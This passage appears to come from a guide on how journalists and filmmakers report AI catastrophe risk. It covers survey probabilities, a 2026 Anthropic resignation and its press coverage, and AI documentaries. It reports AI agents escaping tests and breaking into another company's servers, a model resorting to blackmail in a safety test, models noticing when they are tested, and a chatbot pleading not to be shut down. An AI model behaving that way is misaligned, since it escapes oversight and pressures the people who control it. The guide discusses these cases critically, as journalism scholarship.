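A journalist could truthfully write "experts see a 2% risk" or "experts see a 10% risk" from the same table, but either would mislead without saying that the 2% assumes slow progress and the 10% assumes rapid progress. Using the figures for 2100, a reader who thinks there is a one in four chance of rapid progress, and otherwise expects slow progress, would estimate the overall risk as (0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%), or 4%. The event would kill more than 800 million people, but it is much less severe than extinction because most of humanity would survive.

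The experts thought smaller disasters were more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. A story that calls both this event and the death of a tenth of humanity a "catastrophe" could make the experts seem to contradict themselves.

### How to report a probability

Journalists who report a probability of catastrophe should say who gave it, what period it covers, what conditions apply and what question produced it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) shows how to do this in a note on three researchers' estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it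 at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. Even setting aside the conditions, the periods make a big difference. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 70% chance over three years is about 33% a year. The second figure is seven times the first but implies more than thirty times the annual risk.

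Who is asked matters as much as the period. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked a question adapted from Grace's, gave a median of about 50% before the event, compared with the researchers' 5%. People who attend a talk on extinction are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had also changed the wording slightly. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that attendees at a February 2026 summit for specialists in existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed with one another.

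Forecasters and subject experts differ too. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median subject expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Those figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and disease, so it would be wrong to quote them as the risk from AI.

Professional researchers can also misreport their own questions. In an early report, the Forecasting Research Institute presented answers as the probability of a scenario, when it had asked people to predict how the panel would later judge that scenario. Readers pointed this out, and the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction. Journalists therefore have reason to read the questionnaire even when a summary looks clear.

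AI models are a new but weak source of such figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered Grace's question. The answers may show what models tend to tell users, but models learn from what people have written, so a reporter shouldn't count them as 241 more experts. In November 2026, the study still used the 2023 survey as its benchmark for human opinion, which shows how long a figure can stay in use.

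A short news item could say, "In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. Some gave it almost no chance and others thought it likely." That takes about ten seconds to read aloud. If that is too long, the item can leave out the number and say that researchers disagree widely.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

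Some editors fear that qualifications will make the audience trust a report less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments on nearly 6,000 people, including one on the BBC News website. When they gave a figure with a numerical range, people saw that it was uncertain but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Vague wording, such as a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower, reduced trust more.

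Those experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, which are uncertain because statisticians measure a sample. Uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from experts disagreeing, which may be harder to communicate. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that ranges and margins of error usually did no harm to trust or belief, while reports of disagreement among scientists often did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Reporters can't honestly leave out the disagreement to protect the audience's trust, but they can at least explain why two experts disagree, perhaps because one expects much faster progress.

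### How small a risk deserves attention

Most researchers in these surveys think a catastrophe is unlikely, so an editor could reasonably ask why it needs regular coverage. The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A simple version of the arithmetic is:

lowest probability that justifies attention = loss that would justify attention if it were certain ÷ possible loss

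Suppose an editor would cover any problem certain to kill 8,000 people. A one-in-a-million chance of AI killing all 8 billion people has the same expected death toll. The researchers' median estimate of 5% is 50,000 times higher.

Price's benchmark is commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. If LeCun's estimate were just under 0.01%, it would still be about a thousand times that limit. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a risk per flight and the other covers the whole future, but the gap is large enough to allow for a lot of imprecision.

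Price also uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to argue for listening to engineers who bring bad news. NASA's managers said their target was no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about one in 100. The shuttle programme ended with two losses in 135 flights. But the engineers had designed and tested the parts that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the kind of AI that most extinction scenarios involve.

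Price was replying to a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The editorial also argued that such talk lets executives dominate the debate while people already harmed by AI go unheard. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, had heard similar complaints from 25 scholars, who said that stories of threat and of miracle solutions distracted the public from what AI could actually do.

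Price replies that societies can attend to both kinds of risk, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss leading AI scientists' concerns with the certainty such high stakes require. This answers the editorial's tone better than its point about who gets heard, since an editor can accept Price's argument and still find that executives supply most of the quotations. The fear that talk of doomsday crowds out everything else has less support. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of the AI articles in Allaham and colleagues' 27-country sample, and in experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did not find that reading about it made people less concerned about immediate harms.

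A deeper objection is that Price's reasoning could justify any alarm. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens an enormous harm unless you hand over your wallet. The threat is almost certainly false, but if the stranger names enough victims, the probability multiplied by the harm outweighs the loss of your wallet. By the same logic, a newspaper would have to cover every crank who predicted the end of the world.

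Price replies that an alarm deserves attention only if people with relevant expertise raise it, and that the probabilities AI researchers give are far from tiny. The first reply is more useful to an editor because it rules out cranks without any arithmetic. The second depends on survey answers that change with the wording of the question. If the true figure were a million times lower than 5%, it would be one in 20 million, which is below Price's aviation benchmark.

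The argument also supports less than some campaigners want. It can show that a danger deserves investigation and regular reporting, but not that the danger is real or that a government should ban anything. Slowing AI down could also lead to deaths if it delayed a treatment or a defence against the next pandemic, so a reporter who multiplies small probabilities by large losses when covering the risks of AI has to do the same for the risks of slowing it down.

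## A worked case: the warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Within two days, reporters had to work out what he had claimed, whether his colleagues agreed and who stood to gain. Many did this well, but others got the claim, the date or the size of the audience wrong, as did some critics of the coverage.

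### Day by day

AI was already prominent in the news. On Sunday 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post that favoured slowing down. Two days later OpenAI briefed journalists on a mathematical breakthrough and told them it was training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

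**Tuesday 8 September.** Coxon gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted anything, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* points out. In the *Journal*'s story, also published by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Coxon said he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together.

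The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he posted late that day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

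On Wednesday 9 September, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three at length. That evening Axios published an interview with Coxon. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from the interview that Coxon had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. *PBS News Hour* gave the story seven minutes in *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), where the presenter interviewed the *Journal*'s reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, rather than Coxon. By the end of the day Coxon had a Wikipedia article.

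On Thursday 10 September, commentators began to ask how much substance the warning had. Fortune published a critical column, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), and an article on the story's popularity, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Coxon had by then also spoken to *WIRED*, and *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarised that interview for the technology site eWeek. Politicians in Washington and London were already responding. Later in the month, Coxon appeared on Fox News.

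### Why this warning reached so many people

Researchers had resigned from AI companies with public warnings before, but none had drawn an audience close to this size.

| Warning | Views on X | When someone counted |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not stated |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 150 million | After about two days |

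Coxon's post therefore drew about 150 times as many views as Sharma's in a similar time, and about 25 times as many as Leike's. View counts don't show how many people read a post, because X can count the same person more than once and someone who scrolls past a post may not read it. Lichtenberg gives the figure correctly at first but later reports it as "over 100 million accounts". Fortune disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool for that article and that an editor had checked its accuracy.

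Lichtenberg argues that the public was more willing to listen than before. Most Americans had turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing. Coxon told *WIRED* that it was mostly timing, and pointed to recent cases of AI agents escaping from tests. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it attracted much less attention.

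Colleagues' support probably helped. A reporter could have dismissed Coxon as one unhappy employee, but that was harder to do when current staff agreed with him under their own names. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called his account "broadly accurate".

Lichtenberg also suggests a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people repeat a claim, and others find it more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it too. Which post starts a cascade can depend on chance, such as which large accounts happen to share it first. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

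Lichtenberg describes Leike's post as nearly identical to Coxon's and doubts that the argument made the difference. But the wording differed a good deal. Leike complained that safety had lost out to products. Sharma wrote of a world in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", in a letter that Gizmodo found vague and that included a footnote on "CosmoErotic Humanism". Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone within a few years, which is easy to understand and repeat. Nobody has tested any of these explanations, and they would be hard to separate with only one event.

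### What Coxon claimed

In the post and the interviews that followed, Coxon made four main claims:

- People who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and some executives express more fear in private than in public.
- OpenAI and Anthropic are both acting irresponsibly by racing to build superintelligence that improves itself.
- OpenAI's staff have not absorbed how much is at stake. Anthropic's staff have, but they carry on because they think their competitors would be less careful.
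- On the current path, AI could be out of control by the end of 2027.

He did not say that extinction was certain, give a probability for it, or reveal a secret project. When *TIME* asked what he had seen, he said no single breakthrough had made him leave (the interview is reprinted in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*). He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors.

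That last statement seems to conflict with his charge that Anthropic is irresponsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, one of the more careful reports that day, helps reconcile the two. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, not that it was fake, and he thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. A report that quoted only "neither company is acting responsibly" would have led many readers to expect evidence of broken rules.

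### The headlines

Some headlines claimed more than Coxon or Hubinger had. An extreme case was *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, by the computer scientist and author Cal Newport, which responded to Hubinger's estimate.

| Headline | How it compares with the record |
|---|---|
| "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans" (Axios) | Accurate. Hubinger used almost these words. |
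| "An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030" (Forlini) | Coxon evidently shares this fear, but in the post he attributed the belief to the people building AI. |
| "AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks" (PBS News Hour) | Coxon's complaint was that Anthropic's staff understand the risks and continue anyway. The programme's own summary gets this right. |
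| "Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company" (Mills) | He gave up unvested Anthropic shares but kept his equity in OpenAI, and he disclosed no wrongdoing. |
| "Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People" (Newport) | Wrong. One employee estimated a danger, and the company threatened nobody. |

Different time periods also caused trouble. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, at most a little over four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, his 10% would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think the risk is concentrated in particular years, but a reporter cannot apply the 10% to Coxon's deadline without asking him.

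Nolan called Hubinger's figure close to the 10% median for loss of control in the 2022 survey of AI researchers. But the survey question had no time limit and covered outcomes besides extinction, so Hubinger's estimate was considerably more alarming.

The coverage also contained smaller mistakes. Nolan dated the post to Monday. The Next Web said in one paragraph that Hubinger replied the day after Coxon quit, and in another that he replied the same day. It also called him an executive, while *TIME* called him head of alignment stress testing and Forlini called him head of alignment. His title matters because readers use it to judge how seriously to take the 10% figure. Fortune's two news articles gave the July statement "more than 1,300" and "more than 1,100" signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted 1,324. People probably kept signing, so a report should give the date of its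 count.

### Whether the coverage advertised AI

The technology writer Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, argues that talk of doomsday serves the companies by making their software seem more powerful than it is and preparing the ground for laws that protect them from competition. He says it also distances executives from their own bad decisions and draws attention away from harms such as pollution and damage to workers. The media critic Jeff Jarvis has described the coverage as advertising for the companies' products.

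The companies certainly had a financial interest in how investors saw them. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion in its share offering, and the *Journal* noted that the company stressed responsible development when courting investors. Warning that a product is dangerous can make it sound valuable, and a company that seems honest about the danger may look like the safest investment.

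Coxon's statement that this was "not a marketing stunt" doesn't settle the matter, because anyone running a stunt would deny it. His finances are better evidence. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, and he hoped to write or speak about the future of AI for a living, which fame would help him do.

Hubinger's reply is poor advertising, because an investor who reads that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve its most serious safety problem might reasonably fear accidents, lawsuits or a government ban. Axios also reports that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried in private conversations over several months. Readers can't check those conversations, but they are evidence against the idea that staff express fear only for an audience.

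Coverage can still benefit a company whatever the source intended. Someone could test this by checking whether investors' or customers' interest in Anthropic rose more after 8 September than their interest in similar companies. Bode offers no such evidence. Even if the coverage raised Anthropic's value, that wouldn't show that the danger was invented, because a company can also benefit from coverage of a real danger.

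Reporters can reduce the problem by mentioning the share offerings, describing what current systems have done, and not treating a warning about future models as proof of what today's products can do.

### The public relations allegation

Pirate Wires, an American technology publication, alleged that a public relations firm had arranged the coverage. The outlet has its own interest to disclose, because its founder, Mike Solana, has worked as chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm whose investments include OpenAI.

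Coxon did plan some of the publicity, since he gave the *Journal* the story first. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that he also told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to share the post. An interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, came out on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which made the timing look coordinated. Lambert calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, mainly because nobody involved seems to have expected such a response. He has little sympathy with Coxon's forecast and considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, so he isn't making excuses for someone he agrees with. But his claim about the safety groups is a suspicion, and a news story should label it as one.

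None of this requires a public relations firm, because anyone can email a reporter. To establish the stronger allegation, a journalist would need to find out the firm's name, who paid it and when it started work. It would mean much less if the firm was hired on Thursday to handle hundreds of interview requests than if it had planned the resignation for months. If an advocacy group or a competitor paid, readers should know. But professional help wouldn't make Coxon's claims false, and newspapers print stories every day that began with a company's press office.

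### Whether Coxon offered evidence

Forlini complained that Coxon provided no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he was not blowing the whistle on either company. They are right about Coxon's charge of irresponsibility, because he gave readers no incident or decision by which to judge it. A reporter who spoke to him by phone should have asked for one.

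The claim about what people in the industry believe has better support. Hubinger, Marks and Benton backed it publicly, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Still, "the people building AI" could mean a handful of researchers or nearly all of them. Lambert thinks a substantial group agrees with Coxon but isn't sure it is a majority. Lambert also warns that staff at these companies, especially Anthropic, have become out of touch with everyone else, which could distort their forecasts.

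No one can prove the prediction in the way Forlini wanted, so a reporter can only examine the reasoning. Much of it depends on whether AI systems will soon improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Interconnects argues that people who expect this underestimate how much human decisions and limited resources slow research. A reader replied there that the Hugging Face break-in had already shown a loss of control without any self-improvement. That is a fair point about today's safeguards, but a break-in at one company falls far short of showing that AI will kill everyone.

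Bode's phrase "zero evidence" is therefore too strong for the warning as a whole. Axios was more accurate when it told readers that the warnings were vague and impossible to validate, and explained why it was reporting them anyway.

### Whether he offered a remedy

Forlini also complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do. A friend, an arts reporter, had prompted this complaint by asking in a group chat what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse". In the passages that Forlini and Nolan quote from the post, Coxon urges other AI researchers to speak up, which doesn't tell an arts reporter what to do.

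The post offered no remedy, but he proposed some in interviews. The *Journal* had already reported his view that companies needed either government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He told *TIME* that, at a minimum, the leading companies should agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their own successors. These proposals lack detail about who would check compliance or what would happen if China refused.

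A warning doesn't have to come with a solution. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge should report it even if they don't know how to fix it. Journalists can supply what the source leaves out. A sentence or two on the July statement and the bills before Congress would have given Forlini's friend something to look up.

### Mistakes by the critics

Bode wrote that Coxon spoke out only after making "a small fortune". Coxon told Axios that none of his Anthropic equity had vested, so he had made nothing from those shares. He may have earned a lot at OpenAI, where he still has equity of unknown value. Bode gives no figure, so the accusation is unproven.

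Bode also mocks Coxon for having spent only four months at Anthropic, which is accurate but omits most of his three years in the industry. More seriously, Bode describes Coxon's main concern as software that has "gone sentient" and is contemplating murder. Coxon told Axios that models know when someone is testing them, but that claim is about their behaviour in tests and doesn't require feelings or consciousness. Bode complains that no journalist asked Coxon how he had voted, but Coxon is British and probably could not have voted in an American election.

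Some of Bode's criticism still holds. Bode says *The New York Times* told listeners that Coxon's "rebellion" would "change everything", which nobody could have known. On Fox News, Coxon agreed with President Trump that people had exaggerated global warming. That is a good reason not to rely on him about the climate and to question him harder about other forecasts, but it doesn't affect whether Hubinger and Marks agreed with him about AI.

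### A careful report on 9 September

By the evening of 9 September a reporter had enough information to write the following under a headline such as "Researcher quits Anthropic, saying AI race is out of hand":

> Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on Tuesday. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He did not disclose any specific wrongdoing, and said in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He objects to the race itself, and wants governments to step in or the companies to slow down together. Two Anthropic researchers publicly supported him. One, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. That is a personal judgement, and many researchers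 put the chance far lower. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no time limit. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. The incident shows that developers can temporarily lose control of their systems, but not how likely extinction is. Coxon left before receiving any Anthropic shares but still has equity in OpenAI. Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic recently said that it would put safety before speed when the two conflict. It has not commented on the resignation.

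The statement about safety and speed comes from Huamani's (2026) coverage of the resignation for the Associated Press. The report would take less than two minutes to read aloud. An outlet with more space could add Lambert's doubts about self-improvement, and one with less could cut the survey before cutting Coxon's qualification about Anthropic.

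## Making a documentary about AI

Newspapers reported Jacob Coxon's resignation within a day, but the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, took almost three years to make. Roher uses "apocaloptimist" for someone who thinks AI could bring both disaster and great benefits. *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), *Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025) and *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) take different approaches.

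### The question and the narrator

Roher and Tyrell started with four questions: what AI is, why it is good, why it is bad, and what people need to know about it. Roher compared the task to fitting outer space, China or the Bible into 90 minutes, according to an Associated Press story in the Lethbridge Herald, *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026). Such a broad film invites complaints about what it omits. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) lists several gaps, including the threat AI poses to filmmakers' own jobs, and concedes that some would hardly have mattered in a narrower film.

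A narrower question is easier to answer, and the answer is easier to check. A director could ask who inside one company has the power to stop a release, or follow a call centre for a year after its owner brings in AI agents. A distinctive question also helps a film stand out when AI documentaries appear close together. For example, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* played at the Tribeca festival about ten weeks after *The AI Doc* opened.

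Roher holds the film together by narrating it as an expectant father who asks interviewees whether this is a good time to have a child. His story gives newcomers someone to follow. Ted Tremper, one of the producers, says his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, could explain how the technology works after watching the film. Tyrell was also about to become a father, and *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that his and Roher's babies were born a week apart.

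TheWrap found the approach self-centred. A more serious problem is that a narrator who knows very little can't challenge what he hears. Roher believes the pessimists and then the optimists, much as the producers did when they started. But the team could draw on about 140 preliminary interviews and 3,300 pages of transcripts. A director can keep the naive narrator and still use that knowledge, for instance by having a researcher tell him on camera what an interviewee left out.

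### Whom to film, and what to give for access

Three weeks after the 2023 Oscars, Tremper sent more than 80 emails to leading figures in AI, and six people replied. Many off-the-record conversations followed, and the six helped him reach others. Tremper says in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview with the producers, *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, that he spoke to over 100 people for background and had confidential sources among current or former staff of every lab. More than 40 people appeared on camera.

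Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis were among them. Roher explains in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human* that most of the chief executives the team approached initially said no, and that Tremper kept going back. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, and Elon Musk agreed but dropped out at the last minute. Getting interviews this way took a long time, and a filmmaker with six months would probably have to do without chief executives.

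The access produced at least two memorable answers. When Roher asked Altman to reassure him that everything would be fine, Altman replied, "That is impossible", according to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity*. *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk* (Liedtke, 2026) reports that Amodei compared AI to a train that would squash anyone who tried to stop it. Both answers show how the men see their position, but neither contains a fact that a reporter could check.

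Some critics thought the film was too easy on the executives. Pulliam-Moore (2026) complained of too much access and too little thought in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*. TheWrap objected that the film barely deals with the executives' financial interest in getting everyone to adopt AI. Roher told Toronto Life that he found Altman's views on how companies release the technology "insufficient". A director who thinks this should tell Altman during the interview, give an example, and keep the exchange in the film.

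Viewers also need to know whether the executives set any conditions. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) cites a *Variety* report that public relations teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were impressed by the film, and treats this as a sign that it lacks credibility. This is weak evidence, because a company may like any film in which its chief executive seems thoughtful. A filmmaker can reasonably agree to an interview's length and general subject, but sending the questions in advance tends to produce rehearsed answers. The rule against letting a company approve an article also applies to a film's edit.

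Interviewees without press officers deserve fair treatment too. Emily Bender agreed to take part because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the debate for his audience, and she says that isn't what happened. A director can't promise a final structure, especially on a project that runs two years late, but can tell interviewees who else will appear and warn them if the film changes direction.

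### When the main subject refuses

Adam Bhala Lough spent months emailing and phoning Sam Altman for an interview, and even turned up at OpenAI's offices (Fortune, 2026). In FLOOD Magazine's *An Interview with (the Real) Adam Bhala Lough About His New Film*, Lough said he hadn't seen anyone ask Altman hard questions and get answers. He then commissioned an engineer in India to build "Sam Bot", an AI imitation of Altman, which became the main character of *Deepfaking Sam Altman*.

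Making the refusal part of the story was sensible, and the film shows how easily someone can copy a public figure. But Sam Bot can't replace the interview. It can imitate how Altman talks without having his knowledge, so Lough's hard questions went unanswered.

The bot's most dramatic scene, in which it pleads with Lough not to switch it off for the sake of "the greater good", is also hard to interpret. Liedtke sees the plea as evidence of the technology's tendency towards self-preservation. The chatbot could also have been playing the part that the situation suggested, since its training data probably included many stories about doomed robots. Viewers would need to see the engineer's instructions and the conversation that led up to the plea to judge.

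Lawyers warned Lough about using the clone. He felt safe because OpenAI had released a chatbot voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson after she refused to provide hers. OpenAI denied imitating her, and even if it had, that would not give Lough any right to copy Altman. A better argument is that American law protects satire of public figures. A filmmaker who tries something similar needs legal advice before shooting.

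### Explaining the technology on screen

An AI model has no appearance, so filmmakers are tempted to show humanoid robots. Roher and Tyrell instead used stop-motion animation and drawings from Roher's notebooks. Producer Daniel Kwan says the team wanted to avoid the usual look of technology documentaries. Handmade pictures date slowly and viewers are unlikely to mistake them for AI output, but the filmmaker still has to make sure they show how something works.

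An animation of training could show a model guessing the next word in a sentence, then a program measuring the error and slightly adjusting the model's weights, over and over. That takes less than a minute and helps viewers judge later claims. Muldowney and Bender describe a speaker in *The AI Doc* who moves from language models learning where full stops go to AI uncovering "the patterns of the entire universe and everything in it". A viewer who had seen the animation might ask where the data on the rest of the universe would come from.

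Valerie Veatch, who directed *Ghost in the Machine*, placed AI-generated images alongside archive footage. She says in *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary* (Adams, 2026) that she had expected the difference to be obvious but found that it wasn't. She therefore labelled both kinds on screen. If a filmmaker labels only the AI-generated images, viewers are left wondering whether any were missed.

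The reaction of Tremper's father is encouraging, but he is only one viewer and is related to the producer. Before finishing the edit, a team could show a cut to ten strangers, ask them to explain the main points in their own words, and have an expert check the answers. If several people make the same mistake, the film probably caused it.

### The order of opposing views

*The AI Doc* introduces its speakers in groups. The pessimists come first, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to wipe out humanity and advises against having children. Roher's wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, then tells him to find some hope, and he meets optimists such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. A third group helps him look for a path between the two, and finally he questions the chief executives. Producer Jonathan Wang says this order follows the team's own experience of being horrified, then finding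 some good in AI, and then concluding that nobody could keep the good and filter out the bad.

Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of 57 reviews of the film as positive. Siskind and Gormely praised the film for covering the whole debate without oversimplifying it (*The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise*, 2026). Tallerico liked that the film tries more to start a conversation than to reach conclusions, but wanted more on whether AI's benefits would reach people who aren't rich (*AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, 2026).

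The hostile reviews disagree about which side the film favours. TheWrap wrote that the film gives both sides equal credence and has a generic ending that leaves viewers to work everything out for themselves. Communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* that the film gives the pessimists too much authority. Muldowney and Bender saw hype from both pessimists and optimists.

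Admirers value the film's wide range of speakers, but nearly all its critics are bothered by how little it checks what those speakers say. The producers took this approach because they thought people who felt misrepresented would fight the film and the subject would become as polarised as the rest of American politics. Tremper asked interviewees to convince him so that the film could present their views properly. That is a good way to conduct an interview, but viewers still need help judging the answers.

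In a safety test by Anthropic, a model resorted to blackmail, and Roher asks in the film whether anyone taught it to do that. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, replies that it learned to on its own. Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers had put strong pressure on the model and gone through hundreds of prompts. Ladish could be right that nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but viewers also needed to know that researchers had invented the victim and the situation.

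Three journalists who covered the film didn't say that the blackmail happened in a test. The Associated Press mentioned AI "blackmailing its programmers", Silverstein wrote that a system blackmailed a CEO because it feared being replaced, and Tallerico described one that did so to keep itself alive. If professional writers leave out the test when they repeat the story, most viewers probably will too.

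Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, is less persuasive about Yudkowsky. The review introduces him as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction, which is true but leaves out his many years of work on AI risk. His near-certainty about extinction is unusual among researchers, but concern about it isn't, and the film could have included both facts in a caption. Weiss-Blatt is right that viewers should also know what the speakers have proposed elsewhere. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and another interviewee, Connor Leahy, has called for a 20-year pause.

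A director could organise the film by claim instead. For the blackmail test, Ladish could describe what the model did, an Anthropic researcher could show how the team set up the test, and a sceptic could explain what it doesn't prove. The narrator would then conclude that a model chose blackmail under pressure in an invented situation. This might take four minutes, and no group would have the audience to itself for half an hour. The film would lose some of its emotional swings, but viewers would be better able to explain what they had learned.

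### Arguing a thesis

In *Ghost in the Machine*, Veatch makes her own case instead of presenting each side. She argues that the ideas behind AI grew out of eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children, and that the industry still serves the powerful. The project began when a company invited her to test a video generator. Its racist and sexist output horrified her, and she says the company told her not to ask about it. To research the film, she followed the footnotes in what she read and interviewed more than 30 experts.

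Veatch's historical evidence is strong. Karl Pearson, whose statistical methods underlie some of today's machine learning, was a eugenicist. William Shockley, who helped bring the silicon industry to California, proposed on television that people be paid bonuses to be sterilised. Muldowney and Bender call the film well researched, though Bender appears in it.

When a film argues its case openly, viewers know what the director wants them to believe and can look for gaps in the argument. The largest gap here is between the past and the present. Medical researchers use Pearson's methods to test drugs, so a method's origins don't determine what people do with it now. To explain why a video generator produced a racist picture, a filmmaker needs evidence about its training data and the company's decisions.

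According to Adams, the film also concludes that "artificial intelligence" is now just a marketing tagline. That claim was risky to build on, because within a year an AI system had disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Veatch's case about exploited workers, pollution and concentrated wealth doesn't depend on it, and who controls the technology matters even more if the technology works.

### Staying accurate until release

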